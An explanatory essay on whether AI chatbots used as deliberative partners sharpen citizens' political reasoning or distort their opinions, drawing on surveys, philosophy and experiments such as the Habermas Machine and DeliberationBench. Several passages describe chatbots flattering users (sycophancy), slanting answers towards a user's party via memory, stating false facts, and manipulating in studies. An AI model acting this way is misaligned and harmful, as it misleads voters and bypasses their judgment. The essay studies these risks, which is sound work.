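# AI chatbots as deliberative partners: do they sharpen reasoning or distort opinion?

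## What it means to deliberate with a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their competitors run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce language. People use chatbots mostly to look things up and get work done, but some also talk politics with them. Some philosophers, political theorists and engineers think these conversations could make citizens better at reasoning about public questions. Others expect chatbots to steer people, flatter them, drive them apart or make them all think alike.

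Suppose a voter tells a chatbot that they support a local ballot measure to raise the sales tax by half a cent to pay for more buses. When the chatbot asks why, the voter says that more buses will reduce traffic and that the tax ends after ten years. The chatbot asks whether they would still want the buses if traffic stayed the same. They would, because a neighbour who can't drive has no other way to get to work. The chatbot then makes the best case it can against the measure: a sales tax takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, so the burden would be heaviest for the people who most need the buses, and the city could raise parking charges instead. It also looks up the text of the measure and reports that the tax has no end date. The voter still plans to vote yes, but a little less firmly, and now because the neighbour needs the buses.

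The voter was deliberating, which means weighing reasons for and against a view, alone or with others, before settling on it. The chatbot served as a deliberative partner because the voter used it to test and develop their own view, rather than to decide or speak for them. Deliberation in this sense may or may not lead the voter to change sides.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot listed the races and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose and to reason through his priorities with him, but said it shouldn't tell him how to vote. On immigration, where Johnson leans left, it went through the sitting senator's record and explained that it had found too little on her opponent to attribute any positions to them.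 This was useful, and some of it was deliberation, but much of it was sorting candidates by principles Johnson already held. A full deliberative partner would also have challenged those principles somewhat.

### Other roles an AI can play

The simplest alternative to deliberating with a chatbot is using it as a source of answers. The voter asks when the bus tax expires, reads the reply and leaves. How well this works depends almost entirely on whether the reply is true. Voters can treat bigger questions the same way. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, imagines French voters asking a chatbot on 18 April 2027, the day of the first round of the presidential election, whom to vote for in light of their past months of conversation. Someone who does this is asking for a conclusion without weighing the choice themselves, even if the conclusion is good.

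A mediator works for a group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that shares its name with Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the part communication plays in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, set out how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph with a position and reasons, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
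2. One LLM drafts many candidate statements for the whole group, say 32 of them.
3. A second LLM predicts, from each member's paragraph, how much that member would agree with each draft. The system turns the predictions into one ranking per member.
4. A voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs, the Schulze method, combines the rankings and picks the winners. In effect the system runs a simulated election with drafts as candidates.
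5. The real members rank the leading drafts and write critiques of the one that wins. The system then drafts and selects again with the critiques in hand, and the members vote once more.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. When the researchers tested the system's components, they found that the simulated election accounted for most of its performance. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional share.

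Structured exercises such as deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue and answers the same poll before and after, produce careful discussion among equals but are hard to run for very many people. The attraction of an AI mediator is that it drafts text in seconds, so it might work at that scale. But a mediator is judged by whether the group approves its text. A participant could approve a statement about the bus tax, and feel fairly treated by it, while the mistake about the end date goes uncorrected.

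A delegate acts in its owner's place. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reflects their opinions, ethical intuitions and spending preferences. The agents would read and vote on each bill, and owners could step in at any time. Lavi wants to return to direct democracy, which large societies gave up because nobody has time to form a view on every law. Gudiño and colleagues, whose work Lavi discusses, have tried a simpler version with "digital twins" of citizens, each built from a few demographic facts and some choices between pairs of policies.

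A delegate needs opinions to act on, but does nothing by itself to improve them. Lavi concedes a version of this, noting that people who only give an opinion, with no responsibility for what follows, may well answer on a whim. A citizen could use a partner first and a delegate afterwards, but the delegate would then be acting on views that the partner may have improved or distorted.

Finally, a persuader has a goal that somebody has given it. If the campaign against the bus tax puts a chatbot on its website with instructions to win "no" votes, that chatbot may ask the same questions as a partner and cite the same true facts about sales taxes. Partners can also persuade, in the broad sense of changing beliefs or attitudes through communication, whether by good reasons or not. The persuader differs because its operator counts the conversation a success only if the voter moves in one direction.

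These roles depend on how people set up and use a system. The same LLM can fill all of them, and a single conversation can shift from one to another without the user noticing. For this reason, it helps to know what goes into a chatbot before asking it about a ballot.

### How a chatbot is made

An LLM is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. At each point, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. To continue an argument about sales taxes well, the model has to learn what people usually write about them, including which objections follow which claims. This is why a chatbot can make a decent case for nearly any position that people have defended at length. The training text is also the first political influence on the model, which learns views and framings roughly in proportion to how often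 they appear there. Those proportions may not match the ones among citizens. The amount of text also varies widely by issue, from millions of pages on a national immigration debate to perhaps a dozen on a county bus tax.

A model trained only to predict the next word converses poorly, so developers train it further. Usually, people compare alternative answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the LLM towards answers that would rate highly. The Habermas Machine was trained in a similar way, using participants' own rankings. Companies also write rules of conduct, such as staying even-handed on contested questions, and train the model to follow them. Both methods affect how chatbots discuss politics. If raters like answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to side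 with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. The rules can also change quickly. Johnson remembered that ChatGPT had once simply declined to discuss politics. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models, so outsiders can hardly tell what biases shape the answers. OpenAI states that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.

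Badouard notes that, besides training, the wording of the question, moderation filters and the user's past conversations affect a chatbot's answer. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, measured the effect of past conversations just before the US midterms. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 ChatGPT users put political questions to their own accounts, asking each question twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers used the repeats to measure how much two answers differ by chance. Two other LLMs, which were not told which answers had drawn on memory, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from pro-Democratic to pro-Republican.

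ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, though, its answers shifted towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect from a preliminary analysis. The shift seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since sources and tone hardly differed, and a reader would have trouble noticing it. A rule against endorsements therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral answer.

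### How many people talk politics with chatbots

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 24% used chatbots daily and 51% did not use them (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*). About four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026). *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

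In mid-October 2026, 8% of U.S. adults told Pew they were using chatbots for information about the November midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The survey covered 5,273 people from a randomly recruited panel. Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the details. Use was more common among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%). Among users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is roughly 3% of all adults, but the estimate is imprecise because the margin of error among users is nearly six percentage points.

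Other surveys report much higher numbers. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates ranging from Pew's 8% to 40% in a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% sometimes do. In a May poll by Change Research, described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Britain, one adult in five used a chatbot or an AI search service to find out about the country's 2026 elections, according to figures from the think tank Demos, reported in the newsletter Anchor Change.

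Most of the spread between surveys probably comes from their questions. Fewer people will say yes to "Are you using a chatbot for this election?" than to "Do you ever use one to learn about politics?", and some surveys count AI search while others don't. AI search is the largest unknown. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Many of them would not say they had consulted a chatbot.

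All of these figures count people who wanted information or advice. No one knows how many wanted an argument, but the number is likely to be small. In Verasight's survey, 63% of respondents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. Many people already turn to chatbots habitually for answers, but using them as deliberative partners is, for now, mostly a proposal and a subject of experiments.

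### One conversation, two effects

Suppose the voter's support for the bus tax was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 before the conversation. Here are some ways the conversation might end.

- Support stays at 80. The voter now knows that the tax has no end date and can state the case against it fairly.
- Support falls to 40, because the missing end date matters a great deal to this voter.
- Support falls to 40, because the chatbot made up a figure about the cost of the buses.
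- Support rises to 95, because the chatbot called the voter's reasons excellent.

A researcher who recorded only the number could not tell whether an opinion fell because of a fact or a fabrication, and would conclude that nothing happened to the voter who stayed at 80 and learned the most. Recording only the quality of people's reasons could miss a case where a thousand voters each came away with better arguments but all moved the same way, because one company's model picked which arguments to offer. Certainty can also shift while everything else stays the same. Batista worries that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

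Asking whether chatbots sharpen reasoning or distort opinion raises two questions about the same conversation. The first is whether the person's reasons improved. The second is whether their opinion changed and, if so, what changed it. Any combination of answers is possible, so evidence on one question doesn't settle the other.

Neither question has an obvious answer. Badouard points out that sociologists of the media have found since the 1950s that people take their opinions mainly from those around them, and that newspapers and broadcasts have little direct effect. Chatbots might be different, since they talk like people and can keep up a personal exchange for months. Experiments have to settle this, and they need a control group of participants who do not get the treatment, because voters' opinions drift during a campaign anyway and some people change their answer merely because someone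 asks them twice. The choice of control group also determines what an experiment can show. Comparing people who discussed the bus tax with a chatbot to people who did nothing shows whether the conversation had an effect. To learn whether the back-and-forth mattered, the researcher has to give the control group the same arguments on a printed page.

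## The case for giving every citizen an AI interlocutor

Under the proposal, each citizen would have an AI conversation partner, or interlocutor, that asks for reasons, raises objections and leaves the conclusion to the citizen. The idea comes from writers working on quite different problems: how to teach ethics, how to keep software from steering people, and how to hold a public debate among more than a few hundred people.

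### What the authors want built

In the earliest version of this case, which has little to do with politics, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2019) described a virtual assistant that would improve people's moral reasoning by questioning them. Lara developed the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) and named the assistant SocrAI. The user starts by proposing an answer to a moral problem. SocrAI checks whether the facts are right, the words are clear and the conclusion follows, and asks about anything that fails. The user then defends or revises the answer, and the questioning continues. SocrAI could explain what the main ethical theories imply for the case, but it would never favour one. Lara also wants it to warn users who are too tired or hungry to decide well, and to use virtual reality to show them a situation from someone else's position.

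Lara chose to have SocrAI ask questions after rejecting more directive designs. The most appealing of these was an adviser that asks users to rank their own values and then works out what those values imply. Users can accept its verdict without understanding how it follows, and without the adviser they would decide no better than before, even though the design seems respectful. Users of SocrAI should eventually no longer need it.

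One worry is that a coach with no values of its own will train people to argue cleverly for anything. Lara replies that requiring consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts rules out many moral positions, but admits that several irreconcilable ones would remain. That may be enough for an ethics course, but much political conflict is between positions that meet these requirements.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, starts instead from the problem that as life gets more complicated, people will rely on AI for more of their decisions, and whoever designs the AI will then frame their choices. This framing works like a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented to shift what people pick without removing any option. For example, an employer nudges staff to save by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. People can see a nudge like that and complain about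 it together, but if an AI tailors a different nudge to each person, they have no shared experience to complain about.

Koralus would rather have AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have met the main views and the hard questions but doesn't try to convert them. The goal is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if, by their own standards, it would stay the same whichever further questions they considered from an appropriate range. Take someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor asks about a person who, at noon, looks at a watch that has stopped at twelve and so correctly believes that it is noon. Most people conclude that this isn't knowledge and give up the definition. Although the tutor raised the question, they changed their own minds. Similarly, a voter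 whose support for the bus tax would collapse on hearing that it has no end date is not in equilibrium. A voter who still supports the tax after considering the lack of an end date, the burden on poor households and the alternative of parking charges is much closer.

This definition depends heavily on what counts as an "appropriate range". Koralus says that communities of truth-seekers work out over time which questions matter, and grants that a tutor's own view guides which ones come up. Philosophers may agree well enough on the questions while disputing the answers, but voters often disagree about the questions too. One side thinks the bus tax is about people who can't drive, and the other thinks it is about whether the city wastes money, so choosing the questions already favours someone. Partly for this reason, Koralus wants users to own and control their systems, with privacy strong enough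 to protect freedom of thought and a market of competing tutors.

*Human-AI Political Symbiosis* (Furlanis and Cerovac, 2025) does not propose an interlocutor for each citizen, though it can read as if it does. In its "weak" symbiosis, people and AI systems improve each other's abilities to reach some democratic goal that neither could reach alone. In the "strong" kind, neither could function in a democracy without the other. Furlanis and Cerovac are mainly concerned that people can no longer tell real material from fabricated material, while AI systems in principle can. They come closest to proposing an interlocutor in one sentence, which suggests that AI could point out flaws in reasoning and ask questions that provoke critical thinking. They do give a reason to want one, because they argue that education and regulation have so far failed to protect citizens' judgment.

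*Bridging the Divide* (Willis, 2026) compares an LLM to a rehearsal room, where people can test reasons and explore opposing views without the social consequences of doing so in front of others. This would help with disagreements that are awkward or hurtful, and it would spare members of marginalised groups some of the work of repeatedly explaining themselves. It might also help with deep disagreements, because the LLM can point out that the parties are starting from different frameworks. Willis says that none of this can properly replace democratic dialogue.

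The proposal closest to mass politics, in Enríquez, Pei and Pentland's *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), makes Socratic questioning one stage of an online public debate. An LLM takes each participant through one or a few rounds of reflection on a contentious topic, and participants then exchange arguments with each other. Other AI tools summarise and moderate. Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest that, before a group meets, an AI could test people's assumptions and coach those who struggle to put their views into words. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Karacapilidis and colleagues describe an assistant that checks facts, detects contradictions and helps citizens build arguments.

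The designs range from a few minutes of questions on a website to a lifelong personal tutor. Giving every citizen an AI interlocutor would combine Koralus's personal tutor with the reach that Enríquez and colleagues want.

### The argument behind them

The authors put it in different ways, but most of the case comes down to five premises:

1. A person who knows only their own side of a question does not know their own reasons.
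2. Human opponents who are willing and able to argue are scarce, costly or socially risky.
3. An LLM can state the opposing case well.
4. Having to answer that case improves a person's reasons.
5. Developers can offer such an LLM to everyone cheaply.

If all five premises are true, an AI interlocutor would give people something valuable that most of them now lack. But none of the premises is about which way the conversations would move people's opinions, so anyone who concludes that every citizen *should* have an interlocutor is also assuming that it would improve their reasons without distorting their views.

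### Knowing only one side

Premise 1 comes from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which defends free discussion. Turner (2021), in *Updating Mill on Free Speech*, divides this defence into two cases. If the accepted opinion might be false, silencing its critics denies people the chance to correct it, and if it is true, silencing them makes people lose their understanding of why it is true. The premise belongs to the second case, where Mill writes that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

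Mill contrasts politics with geometry, where all the argument is on one side, so a student who has learned the proof has learned the grounds. On a disputed question, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of reasons. Mill thinks three-quarters of the case for any political opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour rival opinions. A voter who supports a bus tax but can't say why anyone would oppose it is therefore missing most of the case for it.

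Taken literally, this is too strong. Even without hearing any objections, the voter knows that a neighbour needs the bus to get to work, which is a good reason. But they don't know whether it outweighs the reasons on the other side, and that weaker claim is enough for the argument.

Mill also considers a more practical objection, that ordinary people don't need to know the other side as long as experts can answer it. He replies that experts can only answer objections that someone is free to raise, and that in Protestant countries each person is responsible for their own choice of religion and can't pass that responsibility on to teachers. Voters are in much the same position, but a single ballot may cover dozens of issues, and nobody can examine them all to Mill's standard. Koralus agrees that taking on questions without limit leads to paralysis. Premise 1 therefore supports arguing hard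 about a few issues that matter, but not having a permanent debating partner on every issue.

Mill argued that society shouldn't silence opponents, not that it should supply everyone with one. He comes closer to the proposal when he says that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find.

### Why not argue with a person?

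Organised deliberation among people is scarce. According to Enríquez and colleagues, even well-funded deliberative polls reach at most a few hundred people, and citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. Informal argument is difficult too, because people tend to live among others who think like them, their friends punish unorthodox opinions, and partisans expect hostility because they overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Lara adds that shy or irritable people may get on better with a machine than with a human teacher.

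But the voter can find opposing arguments even with few opponents to talk to. Reading the "no" campaign's free leaflet takes five minutes. The leaflet can't reply to the voter's objections, so premise 2 favours a chatbot over a leaflet only to the extent that replies matter.

The social risk may also be useful. Someone who has to defend the tax to a sceptical colleague will probably prepare, because it is embarrassing to have nothing to say. No one needs to be embarrassed in front of a chatbot. This is a clear gain for people who would otherwise avoid the subject, which is the case Willis has in mind, but the chatbot might be an easier and worse substitute for those who would have talked to the colleague.

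### Whether an LLM makes a good opponent

Mill would have had doubts about premise 3. He thought people had to hear the other side's arguments from those who actually believe them and "do their very utmost for them", not just from their own teachers, along with refutations. An LLM arguing against the bus tax has no stake in the outcome and will argue for the tax if asked.

How damaging this is depends on why Mill wanted believers. His stated reason is that a person must meet the arguments in their most persuasive form and feel their full force. If so, sincerity is only a means to that, and a good enough imitation would do. He accepts a devil's advocate as a fallback, which supports this reading. But believers know which considerations move people like them, and these may not be the ones that look best in writing. An LLM has to learn them from text, so it will do this better for groups that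 write a great deal than for groups that write less. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that LLM summaries underrepresent minority views.

None of the 21 philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) thought that the LLMs of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking, though some saw a use for them in teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic. They called the models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly". The philosophers came from 14 American departments and were interviewed for 30 to 60 minutes each about how they develop ideas and whether LLMs help. Those with little experience of LLMs tried GPT-4 during the interview.

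Their complaints were of two kinds. The models were too neutral: they laid out all sides, committed to none, and gave way or contradicted themselves when someone pushed. They were also too servile, in that they answered questions but never asked any or pursued a line of thought of their own. Ye and colleagues describe what was missing as "selfhood", meaning stable views and memories that a system draws on consistently, and "initiative", meaning goals that may differ from the user's. They then sketch three roles that an LLM might fill:

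- An Interlocutor has both. It takes positions, disagrees, and changes its mind when the user makes a good point.
- A Monitor has initiative but no views to defend. It brings up alternatives and asks uncomfortable questions about method.
- A Respondent has a definite set of beliefs and reacts from them to whatever the user proposes.

Lara's neutral SocrAI is essentially a Monitor, while Mill's ideal opponent is a Respondent or an Interlocutor. This disagreement about what to build is harder to resolve in politics than in philosophy, because a chatbot with firm opinions would be a better critic but also a political force if it talked to millions of voters. A Respondent that argues a side the user has chosen, and says so, seems the safest way to get some of the benefit.

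The leading models of late 2026 reason far better than GPT-4 did, so the complaints about vagueness and self-contradiction in the interviews are probably out of date. ChatGPT now has the memory that the philosophers missed, although the Princeton audit found that this memory tilts answers slightly towards the user's party. A user can get objections or questions by asking for them, and Ye and colleagues already thought that moderate changes to the instructions might be enough for some of their roles. Research that Enríquez and colleagues cite also found that messages written by LLMs shift attitudes to policies as effectively as messages written by people.

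LLMs' default behaviour has improved less. They are still even-handed as a rule, and Enríquez and colleagues count sycophancy among the main obstacles to using them for deliberation. Premise 3 is largely true of what an LLM can do on request, but much less certain when someone types in an opinion without making a specific request.

### Why answering might improve reasons

The best theoretical support for premise 4 comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for use in arguments, to convince others and to judge what others say. They think its biases make sense given that purpose, whereas the traditional view holds that reasoning is for working things out in private and treats the biases as faults.

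When people produce reasons, they look for ones that support their own side and stop at the first that seems passable. This saves effort if somebody else will point out the weaknesses. People are much more demanding when they judge the reasons of someone they disagree with. So two people who disagree, and who both want the right answer, can each find the faults that the other overlooked. A person thinking alone has nobody to do this, and tends to collect reasons for what they already believed and become more confident in it.

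A standard illustration is the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about one person in ten solves it alone, but most small groups solve it when they talk it over. The puzzle has a provably correct answer, though, so a group member who finds it can show the others why it is right. Nobody can do that for the bus tax, so arguing about it may well help less.

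If the theory is right, the chatbot has to disagree and reject weak reasons, and the user has to care about convincing it, or at least about having an answer. An opponent should work better than a polite questioner, because a chatbot that only asks "Why do you think so?" invites the voter to list more points in favour of the tax, which is close to reasoning alone. But in one experiment that Enríquez and colleagues describe, an LLM that only asked people for arguments on their own side made their positions less extreme, without making their arguments any better.

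Unlike a human opponent, a chatbot that raises an objection to the bus tax will also write the voter's reply if asked. Premise 4 then fails, because the voter hasn't answered the objection. Most commercial chatbots will both make information easier to get and weigh it for the user. Enríquez and colleagues say that AI should do the first but shouldn't take over the slow work of weighing.

### Cheap enough for everyone

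In 2021 Lara expected a Socratic assistant to be too expensive for many people at first, but hoped that its price would fall as mobile phone prices had, perhaps with help from public subsidies. Anyone with an internet connection can now use a capable chatbot for free, and Enríquez and colleagues report that the cost of running a model of a given quality has dropped roughly tenfold a year. Adding a participant takes some computation but none of a facilitator's time.

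However, the chatbots that have become cheap are general-purpose ones that companies own and run. The private, user-owned tutor that Koralus describes would probably cost more. A low price also doesn't create demand. Many adults still don't use chatbots, and Lara concedes that only people who share something of Socrates' conviction that an unexamined life is not worth living will put up with constant questioning. If those people already examine their opinions, the interlocutor will mostly reach the citizens who need it least.

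### What should happen if the argument is right

The premises lead to predictions that experiments can check.

- People who have argued with a chatbot should be able to state the opposing case better than people who haven't, in terms that opponents would accept as fair.
- They should also do better than people who read the same arguments on a page. If they don't, a leaflet is enough.
- A chatbot that objects should improve people's reasons more than one that agrees with them, and probably more than one that only asks for their reasons.
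- The improvement should last when the chatbot is gone, and should carry over to topics that never came up. This is the standard by which Lara rejected the moral adviser.
- Opinions that survive the conversation should be sturdier afterwards. Someone who has reached Koralus's equilibrium should rarely be caught out by a new objection.
- The people with the fewest opponents in daily life should gain the most.
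- Where people end up should depend very little on whose chatbot they used. If two models with different political slants ask a similar group of voters about the bus tax, and one group drifts towards yes while the other drifts towards no, then the models are doing some of the deciding.

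## How to tell better reasoning from distorted opinion

Four people discuss the bus tax with a chatbot, and each person's support rises from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. Ruth learns that the new buses will start running early enough for the first shift at the hospital. Omar's chatbot tells him, falsely, that the tax ends after ten years. Lena supports the tax more after she makes one remark in its favour and the chatbot calls her unusually perceptive. Carl keeps objecting, gets three new paragraphs in reply each time, and finally agrees so that he can stop.

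Only Ruth clearly has a better reason than before. A researcher needs a standard to explain what went wrong for the others. The main candidates are truer beliefs, better arguments, endorsement on later reflection, freedom from pressure and deception, and resemblance to a fair procedure. These standards lead to different judgments about the four people, and all of them have gaps.

### Truer beliefs

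The simplest standard is whether people believe more true things and fewer false ones after the conversation. It distinguishes Ruth's case from Omar's, and a researcher can apply it with a quiz. But it doesn't capture what happened to Lena and Carl, whose beliefs about the facts stayed the same.

A factual quiz covers only part of most political questions. It can't settle whether a sales tax of half a cent on the dollar is a fair way to fund bus service. Accurate beliefs can also mislead when someone has selected them for effect. A campaign chatbot could teach voters six accurate facts about how sales taxes burden poor households and nothing about who rides the bus. Those voters would score higher on the quiz but still have a one-sided picture of the tax.

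### Better arguments

Mill cared whether people know the reasons on both sides. This standard applies to values as well as facts, but Carl does surprisingly well on it. He has read a dozen paragraphs in favour of the tax and could probably repeat them, although none convinced him.

Judging reasoning also requires grading the arguments, and the available measures are crude. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to score 6,232 statements that 617 Americans made in online group discussions. The justification score recorded whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. When a group's statements scored higher, its opinions followed the balance of support in the discussion more closely. That suggests people respond to reasons, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good argument, because an anecdote can be vivid and unrepresentative.

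A bigger problem is that people can use better arguments to protect a conclusion they never question. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) discuss evidence that partisans argue against information that contradicts their views and accept information that supports them, which psychologists call directional motivated reasoning. A partisan who debates a chatbot this way may get better at rebutting opponents while becoming less open to changing their mind. People reason more accurately when they expect to justify their judgments to others, or when they think their judgments will have consequences. The quality of someone's arguments doesn't show whether they were trying to be accurate or defending a view they already held.

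### Endorsement on reflection

Koralus wants people to change their minds using their own judgement, whoever raises the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines rational persuasion as influencing people with honest, rational arguments so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. This is the best standard for Carl's case. By the next morning, with no chatbot to placate, he will probably be back at 4. Lena might go back too if she realised what had changed her mind.

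People can also keep a new belief without understanding the reasons for it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes between having an AI do the inquiry while the person decides what to believe, and letting the AI decide that too. People who let the AI decide may be unable to explain in their own terms what they believe and why. A researcher could check for this by asking people for their reasons a week later, without the chatbot.

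Omar's case is a problem for this standard because he will sincerely endorse his new opinion for as long as nobody corrects him. Proper reflection could be defined to include learning the relevant facts, but then the standard depends on the first one, truth, and surveys cannot observe what people would think after such reflection. A later opinion is also not always a more considered one, since people may have seen a month of campaign advertising in the meantime.

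### Freedom from pressure and deception

Persuasion includes both good and bad influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Rational persuasion openly offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and works only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Coercion (forcibly restricting someone's options) and nudging are separate categories.

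On this view, manipulation always wrongs the person because the process doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. It may also lead to a bad outcome. If the chatbot's praise had been meant to lower Lena's guard, it would have wronged her even if the bus tax were an excellent idea.

Manipulation is hard to define. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts define it as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging and threatening to sulk among the tactics that people reasonably call manipulative, and the target can plainly see both. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason also leaves cases out. If a campaign chatbot pretends to share a voter's faith, the trick works only because the voter infers that the chatbot can be trusted.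 *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples have severely undermined both definitions, and that the most influential alternative, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, also fails.

When a chatbot misleads someone, it can be unclear whether anyone intended it. Omar's chatbot may simply have misread the ballot measure. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether terms like manipulation apply to a system's output when no human user intends the influence. If they don't, nobody deceived Omar, but his opinion still rests on a falsehood. It therefore seems more useful to ask whether a chatbot misleads people or bypasses their judgment than what it intends.

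Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts doesn't measure their effect either. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, some of which used models told to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that avoids all these tactics can still be wrong, or too bland to improve anyone's reasoning.

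### A fair procedure

One could accept a change of opinion, whichever direction it moves, if it resembles what happens when people deliberate under good conditions, just as people who disagree about a verdict can agree that the trial was fair. The deliberative poll is the leading candidate for such conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988, and organisers have since run more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

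*America in One Room*, which Fishkin and colleagues ran in September 2019, shows how it works. A random sample of 526 American registered voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10, then spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing them in groups of about 13. Their briefings gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with opposing views had checked them. Moderators trained to hide their own opinions led the groups, and participants also put questions to panels of competing experts. At the end, they rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. The groups never voted or tried to reach consensus, which reduced the pressure to go along with the majority. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times.

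The discussion seems to matter. When organisers of earlier polls tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### DeliberationBench

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use these polls as a yardstick for chatbots. They argue that a deliberative poll avoids the main worries about influence because it is nonpartisan, its participants learn relevant facts and hear from opponents, and those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they recognise. If conversations with a chatbot shift opinion on the same proposals in the same directions, that is some evidence that the chatbot's influence is acceptable. If the directions differ, someone should find out why.

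The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover taxes, benefits, climate and energy, voting rules and AI. More than half concern chatbots, for example whether designers should make them as human-like as possible. The researchers recruited 4,088 US participants online. Each participant rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, talked with a chatbot, and rated the same proposals again.

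Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with a chatbot, and the rest, the control group, talked with one about travel. A control group that did nothing would have been much less useful, because merely using a chatbot might change someone's view of how chatbots should behave.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, all widely used in 2025. In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret. Participants could send or edit a ready-made opening message that asked the chatbot to be their discussion partner and help them explore their views. The experiment therefore tested roughly what an ordinary user would get by asking a general-purpose chatbot to be a deliberative partner. On average, the conversations lasted ten minutes and participants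 sent 6.6 messages.

Afterwards, 44% said the conversation had changed their views, with almost the same figure for American politics and AI policy. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the AI ones, counting movement in either direction. Part of that is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. The shifts were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers instruct models to persuade.

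The main test compared the average change on each proposal after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. If there were no real relationship, a link this strong would appear by chance about twice in a hundred tries for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and once in a hundred for the AI ones (p = 0.01). The link also held within groups defined by party or by starting opinion. Among people who had talked about travel, the researchers found no evidence of a link (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

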